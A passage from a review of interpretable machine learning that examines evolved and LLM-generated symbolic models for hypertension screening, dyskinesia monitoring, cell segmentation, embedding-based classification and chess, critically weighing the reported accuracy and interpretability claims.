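| GPT-4o, simple prompt and all inputs, with feedback | 0.86 | 0.74 | 57 |
| FEAT | – | 0.80 | 44 |
| Random forest | – | 0.90 | 5,539 |

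The sizes differ from those in the 2023 paper because the follow-up counts operations, constants and inputs. By that count, the FEAT rule has 44 parts, still fewer than the programs written with feedback. Feedback clearly helped, but tuning the numbers improved one program and made the other worse, so the results of 0.85 and 0.86 may be partly due to luck. Averaged across all cross-validation runs, FEAT was slightly better for resistant hypertension.

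Physicians still have to label every patient in the training set, despite the paper's claim that the method needs far fewer training examples than ordinary machine learning. The language model is shown at most 200 patients, but the whole training set is used to calculate the accuracy figures it receives in each round and to choose the final program.

The tuned program from the rich prompt is easy to follow. It adds 0.31 to a patient's score for at least two high readings while on three drugs, 0.28 for repeated visits while on four or more drugs, 0.12 for an average systolic pressure above 140, and 0.07 for an average diastolic pressure above 80. A patient who meets all four conditions and no others scores 0.78. If the record also shows potassium supplements and a diagnosis of low potassium, the program multiplies the score by 0.45, which gives 0.35.

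A doctor could object to that last step because low potassium with high blood pressure is itself a reason to test for primary aldosteronism. An alert that relied on this program alone would miss some of the people it should find. Aldeia and colleagues think the step reflects how the team selected the training patients, some of whom it added because they had low potassium.

Some generated programs were useless, mostly when there was no feedback. A few assigned random weights to the inputs, and others tried to load a machine learning library and train a classifier, although they had no diagnoses to train on. The final program was more accurate for white men (0.90) than for Black men (0.86) or for Black and white women (both 0.82). No group had more than 26 cases, and the measure depends on how common the condition is in a group, so the differences are hard to interpret.

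### Comparing thresholds with guidelines

FEAT's cut-offs of 128.6 mmHg and 10.1 mg/dL look odd to a doctor who is used to round numbers, and La Cava and colleagues suggest 130 and 10 as more intuitive choices. In many symbolic regression systems the problem is worse, because they rescale every input to standard deviations from its mean and a cut-off comes out as something like −0.2. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators*, add a primitive for thresholds to the language:

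$$g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold b, and a larger a makes the rise steeper. The search tunes both a and b. The system then converts b to ordinary units by multiplying it by the input's standard deviation and adding the mean. If blood glucose averages 105 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 30, a threshold of −0.2 becomes 99 mg/dL.

Deng and colleagues compared 13 thresholds from two intensive-care databases and a US health survey with values from medical guidelines. Four were within 10% of the guideline, including fasting glucose at 99 mg/dL against 100 and mean arterial pressure at 69.9 mmHg against 65. Seven were within 20%. Blood lactate in one of the intensive-care databases deviated most, at 4.72 mmol/L against 2.0. The triglyceride threshold, about 30 mg/dL against 150, would label almost everyone as high risk, so a reviewer can reject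 it immediately.

Percentage difference is a poor measure of clinical agreement, however. The models' threshold for blood oxygen saturation was 76%, while the guideline value is 92%. The threshold is within 20% of the guideline, but a patient at 76% is already in serious danger. The models also predicted risk scores that the researchers had computed from the same measurements, so some thresholds may reproduce how the scores were built.

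The formulas were less accurate than those of the best symbolic regression systems. On the three health datasets, their average R² was 0.82, 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 for the best competitor on each. The comparison with AutoScore, a tool that builds clinical point scores, is hard to judge because the paper reports two different results for the new method on the same intensive-care task. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.927 in the comparison with AutoScore, which scored 0.864, but 0.843 in another comparison with the same search budget.

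### A wearable monitor for dyskinesia

People with Parkinson's disease produce too little dopamine, and many take levodopa to replace it. Years of treatment can cause involuntary jerks and spasms, called dyskinesia, which may be violent. About 90% of patients have dyskinesia after ten years on the drug. Doctors try to keep the dose low enough to avoid it, but they see patients rarely, and patients often do not notice their own dyskinesia. *A New Evolutionary Algorithm-Based Home Monitoring Device for Parkinson's Dyskinesia* (Lones, Alty and colleagues, 2017) describes a device that detects dyskinesia with motion sensors on the limbs, head and trunk.

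The dyskinesia study included 23 patients, six recorded for six hours and 17 for two hours. Three clinicians watched videos of the sessions and graded the dyskinesia in each part of the body from 0 to 4. The sensors measured acceleration 100 times a second, and the model used only its magnitude.

The model is a single evolved expression that takes 32 consecutive readings as input, covering about a third of a second. Cartesian genetic programming built it from up to 36 operations, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, mean, minimum, maximum and absolute value. The computer slides the 32-reading window along the recording one reading at a time and averages the outputs. A minute of movement contains 6,000 readings, which produce 5,969 outputs. If the average passes a threshold, the device reports dyskinesia.

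Lones and colleagues evolved expressions to separate grades 3 and 4 from no dyskinesia, and the best had areas under the ROC curve above 0.9. They chose the best one from 50 runs on the first six patients and tested it on the other 17, who wore a different set of sensors. It still separated severe dyskinesia from none. It was less accurate when patients were walking, a slow, rhythmic movement that resembles dyskinesia, but much better than evolved models that used the signal's frequencies. They did not compare it with a neural network.

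Being able to read the expression helped little, because its inputs are 32 raw accelerations and a doctor has no intuition about the minimum of the fourth and the nineteenth. To find out what the expression detects, the team used a post-hoc explanation, averaging the stretches of movement that gave it the highest outputs. They found two rises and falls in acceleration, the second shorter than the first, with a dip at the top of the first peak. The pattern was consistent across the data, but they write that its meaning is "currently unclear".

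### Use in hospitals

In 2023 La Cava and colleagues wrote that the FEAT models needed more refinement and validation before clinical use, and no report of routine use has followed. Some of the same researchers have tested a related alert. The University of Pennsylvania page *Automated Screening to Identify Uncontrolled Hypertension Due to Primary Aldosteronism* describes a tool that scans records and prompts primary care doctors to order screening tests. *Active Choice Nudge to Increase Screening for Primary Aldosteronism in At-Risk Patients* (Passman, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's design and pilot. Neither source mentions FEAT. According to Aldeia and colleagues, such pilots raised screening from 2% to at least 16% of eligible patients.

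The Endocrine Society's 2025 guideline calls for more widespread screening for primary aldosteronism, according to Endocrine News' *AI Model Identifies Patients at Risk of Underdiagnosed Cause*. The review *Primary Aldosteronism* (2026) lists several groups to screen beyond patients with resistant hypertension, including everyone with stage 2 hypertension, and says that fewer than 3% of eligible patients are tested. A rule for resistant hypertension would therefore find only some of the people who need testing.

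ClearSky Medical Diagnostics, a University of York spin-off, sells the dyskinesia monitor as LID-Monitor, with the CE mark that European law requires. The university's *Intelligent medical devices for reducing healthcare costs* lists hospitals in Leeds, Harrogate, Scarborough and Shanghai that have used it to adjust patients' medication at home. The document's total of more than 600 patients also covers a second product, which analyses finger tapping.

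It is less clear whether the monitor became part of routine care. In an entry for a 2018 award, Lones and colleagues wrote that it was in "routine clinical use" at three British hospitals and the one in Shanghai. Lones's entry for the 2021 British research assessment says only that two hospitals in Yorkshire were trying it out. All these accounts come from the developers or their universities. LID-Monitor is not among the five products that NICE, which advises the health service in England, has conditionally recommended for monitoring Parkinson's disease remotely. NICE has asked for more evidence that those five products improve symptoms or quality of life.

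## Cell segmentation pipelines assembled from known filters

The dyskinesia expression was hard to interpret because its inputs were raw accelerations. Microscopy models can instead be built from filters that image analysts have developed over decades, such as those that blur an image, find edges or fill holes. Analysts know what each filter does, so they can read a chain of them step by step.

Biologists need programs like this to find cells in images. Semantic segmentation marks all the pixels that belong to one kind of object, such as tumour tissue. Instance segmentation also separates the individual objects, so two touching cells get two outlines. A laboratory can use the outlines to count the cells and measure their size and staining. Neural networks draw outlines well, but they learn from images that experts have outlined by hand. Outlining cells by hand is slow, and experts don't always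 agree. Stains, microscopes and magnifications also vary, so a laboratory with a new kind of image may have only a handful of labelled examples.

In *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tried to work with only that handful. Their system, Kartezio, uses Cartesian genetic programming to assemble existing filters into pipelines, or sequences of image-processing steps.

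### A library of 42 functions

Kartezio's language has 42 functions, most of which make a single call to OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. They include arithmetic on pixel values, logical operations, edge detectors and morphological operations, which grow or shrink regions of an image. Every function returns an image of the same size and type as its input, so the search can connect any function to any other, and a user can display the result of every step.

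Kartezio stores each pipeline in the Cartesian encoding described earlier. In the published example, each node also has two integer parameters between 0 and 255. A run starts with random pipelines of 30 nodes. In each of 20,000 rounds, Kartezio makes five mutated copies of the best pipeline so far, testing about 100,000 in all. If a copy ties with its parent, Kartezio keeps the faster one, which gives shorter pipelines a slight advantage.

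The user chooses the first and last steps, and evolution cannot change them. The first step usually converts the colours into a more useful form, such as hue, saturation and brightness. The last step, called the endpoint, turns the evolved images into the final answer. For touching cells, the team mostly used the marker-controlled watershed algorithm. It needs two images: a mask that covers all the cells, and a set of markers, ideally one spot inside each cell. The algorithm treats the image as a landscape, floods it from the markers, and draws a border where the water from two markers meets. Because the watershed separates the cells, evolution only has to find a good mask and good markers.

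### Reading a melanoma pipeline

The simplest published pipeline outlines the nuclei of melanoma cells by applying four evolved functions and then a watershed. Cortacero and colleagues chose it as an illustration because it had fewer than five active nodes, so it is not typical.

They explain another pipeline in more detail. It marks whole tumour nodules in tissue from melanoma patients, in which the stain colours melanoma nuclei orange and killer T cells, a type of immune cell, purple. The fixed first step converts the image into hue, saturation and brightness. Eight evolved steps follow:

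| Step | Function | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saturation minus hue | Removes T cells and other cells around the tumour |
| 2 | Gaussian blur of step 1 | Smooths the remaining area |
| 3 | Laplacian of step 2 | Responds where brightness changes sharply, which marks the tumour's borders |
| 4 | Black hat of step 3 | Brings out small details that are darker than their surroundings |
| 5 | Threshold on brightness | Makes a black-and-white map of the area of interest |
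| 6 | Minimum of steps 4 and 5 | Erases anything from step 4 that lies outside the map |
| 7 | Fill holes | Turns the outline into a solid region |
| 8 | Median blur | Cleans up the region's edge |

A fixed threshold then produces the final mask.

Step 1 works because of how OpenCV stores colours. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, numbered from 0 to 179, with orange near 15 and purple near 140. If an orange pixel and a purple pixel both have a saturation of 200, subtracting hue from saturation gives 185 for the orange one and 60 for the purple one. The subtraction has no physical meaning, since it mixes two different quantities, but it separates these two stains. A reader can also work out that it could fail if another laboratory's stain were pinkish red instead of orange. Red lies at both ends of the hue scale, so the stain's hue could jump to about 175 and the tumour would turn dark.

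The team ran the search 100 times on 12 images and tested the pipelines on 12 others. They scored each result by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and hand-drawn regions divided by the total area the two cover. The average pipeline scored 0.85 and the best 0.89. Averaging the outputs of all 100 pipelines raised the score to 0.90, but understanding that result would require reading all 100.

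They also applied the 100 pipelines, without retraining, to images up to 12 times as wide as the training images. The combined outline followed the tumour closely in the one difficult region they show, but they give no score. Caution is warranted because a blur with a fixed width in pixels covers only a twelfth of the distance in tissue when the image is 12 times as wide.

### Nerve cells and 11 test images

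To compare Kartezio with neural networks, Cortacero and colleagues used 100 images of cultured nerve cells, 89 for training and 11 for testing. A predicted cell counts as correct if its intersection over union with a hand-drawn cell is above 0.5. The score is then

$$\text{AP}_{50}=\frac{\text{correct cells}}{\text{correct cells}+\text{false cells}+\text{missed cells}}$$

A program that finds 90 of 100 cells and adds five false ones scores 90/105, or about 0.86.

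The team took the networks' scores from the paper that introduced Cellpose, a network designed for cells. All three networks had learned from the full 89 images, and this version of Cellpose was a specialist trained only on them. Kartezio learned from random subsets of between one and 89 images, with 35 runs for each size. *kartezio*, a page about the software on Libraries.io, gives some of the averages:

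| Method | Training images | AP₅₀ on the 11 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Kartezio, average run | 8 | 0.838 |
| Kartezio, average run | 50 | 0.849 |
| Kartezio, average run | 89 | 0.858 |
| Kartezio, best run | not stated | 0.89 |
| Cellpose, specialist | 89 | 0.91 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89 | 0.80 |
| StarDist | 89 | 0.76 |

On average, Kartezio needed six training images to match Mask R-CNN and three to match StarDist. This is its most impressive result, because it required much less hand labelling. The reason is plausibly that a pipeline has few parameters to set, while a network has millions, and that people have already designed the pipeline's filters.

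The comparison with Cellpose is weaker than the paper suggests. Cortacero and colleagues call their best run's score of 0.89 comparable to Cellpose's 0.91. As with SRBench's best-of-30 results, a user could not identify the best run without the test scores, so a laboratory should expect a score closer to the average. With all 89 training images, false and missed cells make up about 14% of the total in the average run, compared with 9% for Cellpose. Eleven test images are also too few to settle small differences.

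The comparison didn't include networks trained on only three, six or eight images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would have lost. StarDist was also poorly suited to the task because it describes each cell as a shape whose whole outline is visible from one point inside, which works for round nuclei but not for nerve cells with long branches.

Increasing Kartezio's training set from eight images to 89 raised its average score by only 0.02, and the paper reports no visible change between 30 and 80. A laboratory that already has hundreds of labelled images therefore has less reason to use it. The developers later posted an unpublished comparison on BBBC006, another public set of cell images. Two versions of Kartezio, each trained on 20 images, scored 0.822 and 0.879. StarDist and a newer network, CPP-Net, each trained on 538 images, scored 0.976 and 0.981. The comparison does not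 include Kartezio trained on all 538, so the gap could come from the smaller training set, the limits of the filters or both.

### A general model on unfamiliar tissue

The second comparison was on outlining individual melanoma nuclei in tissue images from the melanoma patients, with 12 images for training and 10 for testing. The team tried three ways of coding the colours, each with and without the watershed endpoint, and ran each of the six set-ups ten times. All six scored significantly higher than Cellpose, which reached 0.605. A program that found 75 of 100 nuclei and added 24 false ones would also score 0.605. On the one image shown in the paper, the four-function pipeline scored 0.84 and Cellpose 0.60.

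This time Cellpose was a general model, trained on more than 70,000 objects of many kinds but not on these images. The team gave it only the blue channel and did not retrain it. Kartezio was trained on 12 labelled images from the same group of patients, so it could learn which nuclei to outline and how their stain looked. The result can help a laboratory decide whether to label a dozen images or use a general model without retraining. It does not show that Kartezio learns better than Cellpose, which would require training both on the same 12 images. The statistical tests don't show this either, because they measure how much Kartezio's score varied between runs on the same ten images. Results could also differ on another hospital's images.

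The watershed endpoint significantly improved the scores for two of the three colour codings, so some of the accuracy came from a step that a person had chosen. This is a normal benefit of a domain-specific language, but a user who doesn't know which endpoint suits the task may get worse results.

### How few images are enough?

In the nerve cell experiment, training and test scores were almost equal once Kartezio had nine or ten images. Results on three other tasks in the paper were less encouraging.

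The training set for T cells was five images containing 45 cells, and a prediction had to reach an overlap of 0.7 to count. The average score fell from 0.98 in training to 0.83 on four new images. For clusters of T cells and their targets, it fell from 0.75 to 0.67. For tiny particles released by T cells, the team trained one set of pipelines for each of two dyes, using a single image cut into quarters. The training scores of 0.81 and 0.79 fell to 0.73 and 0.76 on one other image. The team used the test scores to choose the final particle pipelines, so their test scores of 0.84 and 0.85 are probably too high.

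These scores may still be good enough for many experiments, since a biologist can check and correct the outlines. But errors add up when later steps depend on the outlines. In the cluster task, a separate statistical method sorted the outlined cells into T cells and targets with 92% accuracy on 153 cells. When the team then used distance and contact to identify pairs that were attacking or being attacked, 75% of the 52 detected pairs were correct.

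### Newer networks and later versions of Kartezio

The networks in the published comparisons date from 2017 to 2021. Newer ones include Cellpose-SAM, released in 2025, which adapts a large general-purpose segmentation model to cells. The score of 0.605 for an older general model is therefore a poor guide to the score a laboratory could now get without labelling any images. Kartezio would need a new test against current networks, both without retraining and after retraining on the same few images.

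Wilson (2025), in *Methods in Exploration and Interpretability for Automating Discovery*, describes MAGE, an extension of Kartezio that he helped develop. Kartezio's functions all return images, but MAGE also has functions that return other types of data, such as numbers. MAGE keeps the types in separate rows of the graph, so a program can measure something in an image and then do arithmetic with the result.

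MAGE can therefore both outline objects and classify images. On PatchCamelyon, a public set of small images from lymph node biopsies, it labelled 78% correctly as malignant or benign, compared with 84.5% for standard neural networks. That is about 40% more mistakes, though Wilson calls the margin small. One evolved program used the number of different hue values in an image as a sign of cancer. By reading the program, the team could identify a dangerous weakness. Because it classifies the image as a whole, it will give a benign label with too much confidence when a single malignant nucleus lies in an otherwise white image.

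Lavinas, Haut and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the labelling further in *Data sampling via Active Learning in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Biomedical Data*. They use active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples to train on, and report that a small training set need not reduce performance.

The Kartezio paper won the 2024 gold award in the Humies, a competition for evolved results that rival human work, according to GECCO's *Humies Awards* (2024). It is hard to tell how many laboratories use the software. PyPI's *Kartezio* lists version 1.0.2, which runs on a single processor core and can export a finished pipeline as ordinary Python code. The licence allows only academic and non-commercial use. McKenzie and Valitutti, in *Kartezio*, mention a patent application and describe use in clinical studies and diagnosis only as a possibility.

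### Who can read a chain of filters?

An image analyst can read the nodule pipeline fairly easily. Cortacero and colleagues note that analysts often use a Gaussian blur followed by a Laplacian themselves. A pathologist knows far more about tumours but may never have heard of a black hat filter. Wilson argues that people should measure interpretability relative to the intended user, because a model that one group understands may confuse another.

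The intermediate images make this problem less serious. A pathologist who doesn't know how step 1 works can still look at its output and see whether the T cells are gone. This is much harder with a neural network, whose hidden layers may produce hundreds of images with no agreed meaning. The pathologist would find it harder to judge whether step 1 will also work on the next patient's tissue, because that depends on the step's arithmetic.

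Cortacero and colleagues acknowledge that not all pipelines will be as clear as the ones they show, especially when the search can use many nodes and functions. They suggest including pipeline size in the fitness function, as other genetic programming systems do, but have not yet done so in Kartezio. In his doctoral thesis, Cortacero (2023) looked for useful patterns in the structure of evolved pipelines. In *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, Kalkreuth, Cussat-Blanc and Wilson (2025) still listed tools for analysing, simplifying and visualising evolved programs among the field's challenges.

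The paper reports no test of whether pathologists or biologists can follow a pipeline or predict its mistakes. The developers wrote the explanation of the nodule pipeline after the search had finished, and parts of it are vague. For example, they explain the black hat step only as a way to highlight the segmented areas. A user could check whether that step matters by removing it and scoring the pipeline again, which would take a few minutes because the whole program is a short piece of Python.

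## Classifying text and images with symbolic models

Kartezio can start from raw pixels because image analysts have already written filters whose output a person can look at. Primitives for deciding what a whole picture shows or what a text is about are harder to find. In 2025, Khorshidi and colleagues took primitives from a neural network and evolved formulas over its output, while Poesia and Sampaio had a language model write short programs that each measure something a person can name.

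### Formulas over a network's internal vector

A Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, turns a text or picture into a list of numbers called a vector. Normally a final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class, and the model picks the class with the highest score. *From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) replaces that final layer with evolved formulas. The Transformer stays frozen, meaning its weights don't change. The paper uses ModernBERT for texts (768 numbers), DINOv2 for images (1,024) and SigLIP for pictures with captions (1,152).

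A thousand inputs are too many for an ordinary formula search, so the team first divides the vector into three to five parts. An algorithm builds each part one entry at a time, favouring entries that help predict the class and avoiding those that repeat information already in the part. For film reviews, this produced four parts of 178 to 201 entries each.

Each part has its own population of 30 candidates. A candidate contains formulas for all the classes, built from that part's entries, constants and the four arithmetic operations. The program then forms teams with one candidate from each population and adds up their outputs:

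$$z_c(x)=\sum_{v} f_c^{(v)}(x_v),\qquad p_c(x)=\frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Here x_v is part v of the vector, z_c is the score for class c, and p_c is the probability of that class. Fitness is higher when the correct class gets a high probability. In *Multi-population Ensemble Genetic Programming via Cooperative Coevolution and Multi-view Learning for Classification* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025), the populations cooperate through selection and never exchange formulas. Selection keeps both the candidates that classify best alone and those that belong to the best teams, so a candidate that does poorly alone can survive if it supplies what the others lack.

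The team ran the search 30 times on each of five datasets. From the runs that scored about as well as the best on held-out validation data, they chose the one with the smallest formulas. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged here over the classes.

| Dataset and task | Vector entries used | F1, average run | F1, chosen run | Median nodes per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews: positive or negative | 31 of 768 | 0.950 | 0.979 | 70 |
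| 20 Newsgroups: 20 topics | 113 of 768 | 0.776 | 0.810 | 109 |
| MNIST: ten handwritten digits | 17 of 1,024 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10: ten kinds of object | 76 of 1,024 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 164 |
| MS COCO: does the caption fit the picture? | 34 of 1,152 | 0.973 | 0.991 | 270 |

The paper reports no results for other classifiers on these datasets. The companion paper has one baseline, genetic programming with a single population, on eight other datasets. The obvious comparison is with the ordinary final layer that the formulas replace. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that a linear classifier on frozen vectors from the same version of DINOv2 gets 99.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so accuracy and F1 are nearly equal, and the formulas' F1 of 0.991 is slightly worse. High scores on these datasets are therefore mainly evidence that the Transformers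 produce good vectors.

### What d721 means

The appendix prints the formulas. The one for the fifth CIFAR-10 class, which is deer in the dataset's usual order, begins like this, where d₇₂₁ is entry 721 of the vector:

$$z_5=d_{721}d_{501}d_{48}+\cfrac{d_{500}}{d_{812}+d_{404}-\cfrac{d_{721}d_{501}}{d_{48}+d_{500}-\cfrac{d_{812}d_{404}}{d_{721}+d_{501}-\cdots}}}$$

The formula continues for dozens more operations. A patient reader could calculate the score by hand but could not judge whether the formula makes sense. Nobody can say whether a picture should look more like a deer as d₇₂₁ increases, because d₇₂₁ has no unit or name. It is the output of 24 layers of computation on the whole picture, and another network trained on the same pictures could spread the same information over different entries.

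Shorter formulas have the same problem. The first MNIST formula has only 13 nodes:

$$z_1=d_{618}+d_{303}-\frac{d_{12}\,d_{901}}{d_{618}+d_{303}-1.73}$$

Even so, readers can check claims about the formulas because they are printed. Khorshidi and colleagues rank d₆₁₈ as the most important entry for MNIST, based on the average size of the terms that contain it. But all ten printed MNIST formulas start with d₆₁₈, and adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the probabilities. The leading d₆₁₈ therefore cancels out, and the entry affects the answer only through the fractions.

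The CIFAR-10 formulas raise a more serious doubt, because they are probably not the ones that the search evolved. The formula for class 3 uses entries 301, 302 and 303 and the constant 0.3. The formula for class 4 uses entries 401, 402 and 403 and the constant 0.4, and the pattern continues up to class 10, with entries 1001 to 1003 and the constant 1.0. Random variation and selection are unlikely to produce such regular numbering. Some of the formulas also use entries 1031 to 1043 of a vector that has only 1,024 entries. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

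Some of the reported scores are also inconsistent. For the caption task, in which half the pairs match, the paper reports an F1 of 0.991 and an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.933. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one. With an F1 of 0.991, it must be at least 0.98, because both pairs fall on the correct side of the classifier's cut-off that often. Until someone reproduces the experiment, its numbers are weak evidence of what the method can do.

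Khorshidi and colleagues argue that the formulas are explicit and cover every input, unlike an explanation fitted around one prediction. This argument doesn't depend on exact scores, and it holds for the step from vector to class because the formulas are the classifier rather than an imitation of another one. The formulas also use few entries, so a researcher studying what the vector encodes could examine 17 entries instead of 1,024. The team cites work linking some entries of language models' vectors to concepts from psychology, although the links change with the model and layer. They acknowledge that tracing influential entries back to words or image regions requires a further attribution method, which would provide a post-hoc explanation.

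Their rankings suggest that this will be difficult. The same two entries, d₆₈₇ and d₁₁₂, rank highest both for telling positive film reviews from negative ones and for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, so neither is likely to have a simple meaning such as "positive".

They also report well-calibrated probabilities, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. They achieved this by dividing all scores by a constant fitted on validation data, a method that works equally well for an ordinary final layer.

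### Features written as short programs

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses programs as features instead of the network's vector. In its models, called LeaPR (learned programmatic representations), each feature is a Python function with a one-line description that takes a chessboard, image or text and returns one number. Decision trees combine the features.

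Predicting the winner of a chess game from the board position shows why the features are needed. A decision tree that tests one square at a time gains very little information from each test, and can miss a queen on a square it has not tested. A function of a few lines can add up the values of each side's pieces, and even a shallow tree that uses only the difference between the two totals predicts the winner much better than chance.

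Poesia and Sampaio get the functions in two ways. The first, F2, adapts FunSearch. In each round, it trains a random forest on all the features so far and measures how much the forest relies on each one. It then shows the language model the most important features, along with some random others, and asks for ten new ones. FunSearch scores each program separately, but a feature is valuable only if it adds something to the rest. Scoring each feature by the improvement when it was added would favour early ones, because there were few others at the time, so F2 rescores all of them in every round.

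The second method, D-ID3, asks for features while it grows a decision tree:

1. It picks the leaf that accounts for the most training error.
2. It gives the language model the decisions leading to that leaf and some of the examples that end up there, with their correct answers.
3. It tests the proposed features, along with those proposed higher up the same branch, and splits the leaf with the best one.

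When one leaf contained mostly handwritten 8s and 5s, for example, the chosen feature counted the loose ends of the pen strokes. An 8 has fewer of these than a 5 because it is a closed loop. For pictures, the language model received only the class names, so it had to rely on general knowledge.

F2 is a form of LLM-driven program search, and D-ID3 is a decision tree algorithm that requests new inputs as it runs. Neither is classical genetic programming, since they have no crossover and no grammar. Their vocabulary comes from Python libraries such as python-chess, which has functions for listing legal moves and finding the pieces that attack a square.

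### Comparison with neural networks

The final model is a random forest of 500 trees trained on up to 1,000 features. Poesia and Sampaio tried both methods with two small language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The table gives the result for whichever of the four combinations scored best on the test data, which slightly overstates LeaPR's performance.

| Task | Best LeaPR model | Best neural network trained or cited for the task | Random forest on raw input |
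|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: correlation with Stockfish's evaluation | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.306 |
| Chess: chooses the same move as Stockfish | 33.5% | 63.5% | 14.5% |
| MNIST digits | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Human or AI-written text (F1) | 0.988 | 0.990 | – |

The chess engine Stockfish supplied the correct answers. LeaPR learned from 200,000 positions, and the Transformer that Poesia and Sampaio trained learned from 50 million. The Transformer chose Stockfish's move 30.3% of the time, slightly less often than LeaPR. In earlier work, the same design reached 58.5% with 500 million positions, and a network trained to score moves directly, on 15 billion examples, reached 63.5%. LeaPR's forests hardly improved when trained on more than 200,000 positions. LeaPR needed so little data partly because the language model had already learned about passed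 pawns and king safety from its training text.

Models that evaluated positions well on average did not necessarily choose good moves. The model with the highest correlation, built with GPT-4o mini, chose Stockfish's move only 17.2% of the time. Choosing a move means comparing positions that differ by one move, and the model's features were presumably too coarse to distinguish them.

The image results are modest. On Fashion-MNIST, the programs added 0.2 percentage points to a random forest's score with raw pixels, and on both image datasets three of the four LeaPR models did worse than raw pixels. Poesia and Sampaio regard these small greyscale images as little more than a sanity check.

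### Readable features in a forest of 500 trees

LeaPR is interpretable by construction only at the level of its features. A person can read any one feature, but a chess model can contain 50,000 lines of code. Each tree can be up to 50 decisions deep, so a single prediction can involve as many as 25,000 comparisons. Poesia and Sampaio use SHAP, the post-hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find out which features matter.

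SHAP is more useful here than on raw pixels because the input features have names. In the text task, two of the three most important features were the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of characters inside parentheses. The human writers used either all curly or all straight quotation marks, while the AI-written texts often mixed them. The classifier may therefore fail on texts that an editor has reformatted, a risk that cannot be seen from its F1 of 0.988.

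In another test, a LeaPR model classified birds as land birds or water birds. It correctly classified every land bird shown against land, but only 84% of those shown against water. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most influential features measured green vegetation, so the model was relying on the background.

The descriptions are not always reliable. According to its description, one chess feature in the published prompts measures attackers near each king, but its code looks up only the pieces that attack the king's own square, so the result is zero unless a king is in check. Readers therefore have to check the code as well as the description, which isn't feasible for a thousand features.

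### Smaller models with named inputs

The MNIST formulas are short but hard to read because their inputs have no known meaning. The LeaPR forests use meaningful inputs, but they have far too many steps to follow. A model needs both few steps and meaningful inputs for people to understand it, and two later studies come closer to this.

*Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFT, a method for classifying DNA, where a single letter is about as uninformative as a pixel. Like D-ID3, DEFT uses a language model to generate a new feature at each split, such as the share of G in a stretch of 30 letters, but it keeps one tree, at most six decisions deep. In predicting where an enzyme pauses as it copies DNA into RNA, DEFT was 86.9% accurate, compared with 86.8% and 87.6% for two kinds of neural network.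 It was also close to the better network on two other tasks.

Huynh and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping the features readable. Their prompts ask for simple features that a biologist would grasp immediately. Removing that request raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.0% for a tree with one decision, but only from 85.6% to 86.7% for a tree three decisions deep.

In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write one rule at a time as a Python function. Their program, CLIPPER, gives more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong, then prompts the language model with a sample to write the next rule. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that apply and runs without a language model. On tables, a typical model has about 5 to 14 rules. On five spam and sentiment datasets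 with 750 training texts, CLIPPER had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for a conventional rule learner that used the same kind of word tests.

Kumar and colleagues replaced every name in their tables with a meaningless identifier, so that a column such as "age" became an arbitrary code. CLIPPER's error rose only from 22.7% to 23.8%. A person still needs meaningful names to check the rules, so accuracy is poor evidence that a model's inputs mean anything to its readers.

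### How much of the network remains

Khorshidi and colleagues' method still has to run the whole Transformer for every prediction. The formulas replace only the final layer, which was already the easiest part of the network to describe. DINOv2 has about 300 million parameters, and an ordinary final layer for ten classes has about 10,000, so the formulas replace roughly one parameter in 30,000.

LeaPR needs no neural network after training, and each training run cost at most about five dollars in language model fees. But it has matched neural networks only on a few tasks, and not on large collections of colour photographs. It computes all its features directly from the input, whereas a deep network builds later features from earlier ones, which Poesia and Sampaio consider important for harder problems. Stronger language models may write better features, but that alone would not remove this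 limit. MICDE's *Learning Interpretable Models of Scientific Data* describes a University of Michigan project to extend LeaPR to climate science, materials science and neuroscience. Poesia is one of the project's researchers.

Other researchers have tried replacing parts of a network with code. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a Transformer draws on at each point in a text. They replaced a quarter of the heads in three language models of up to about three billion parameters and left the rest of each network unchanged. At best, this raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by an average of 16%.

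## Driving and navigation policies written as programs

Unlike a classifier, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. A small steering error in one corner can bring a car into the next corner from a position that never came up in training. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over a whole run. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Most policies today are neural networks. A policy written as a program is called a programmatic policy.

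### A race car built from feedback controllers

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. At each step, the program reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

Their language is built around the PID controller, a standard design in engineering for holding a reading at a target. It adds up three corrections. P (proportional) is the current error, meaning the target minus the latest reading. I (integral) is the sum of the last five errors, which corrects small errors that persist. D (derivative) is the previous reading minus the latest one, which resists sudden change. The core of the grammar is

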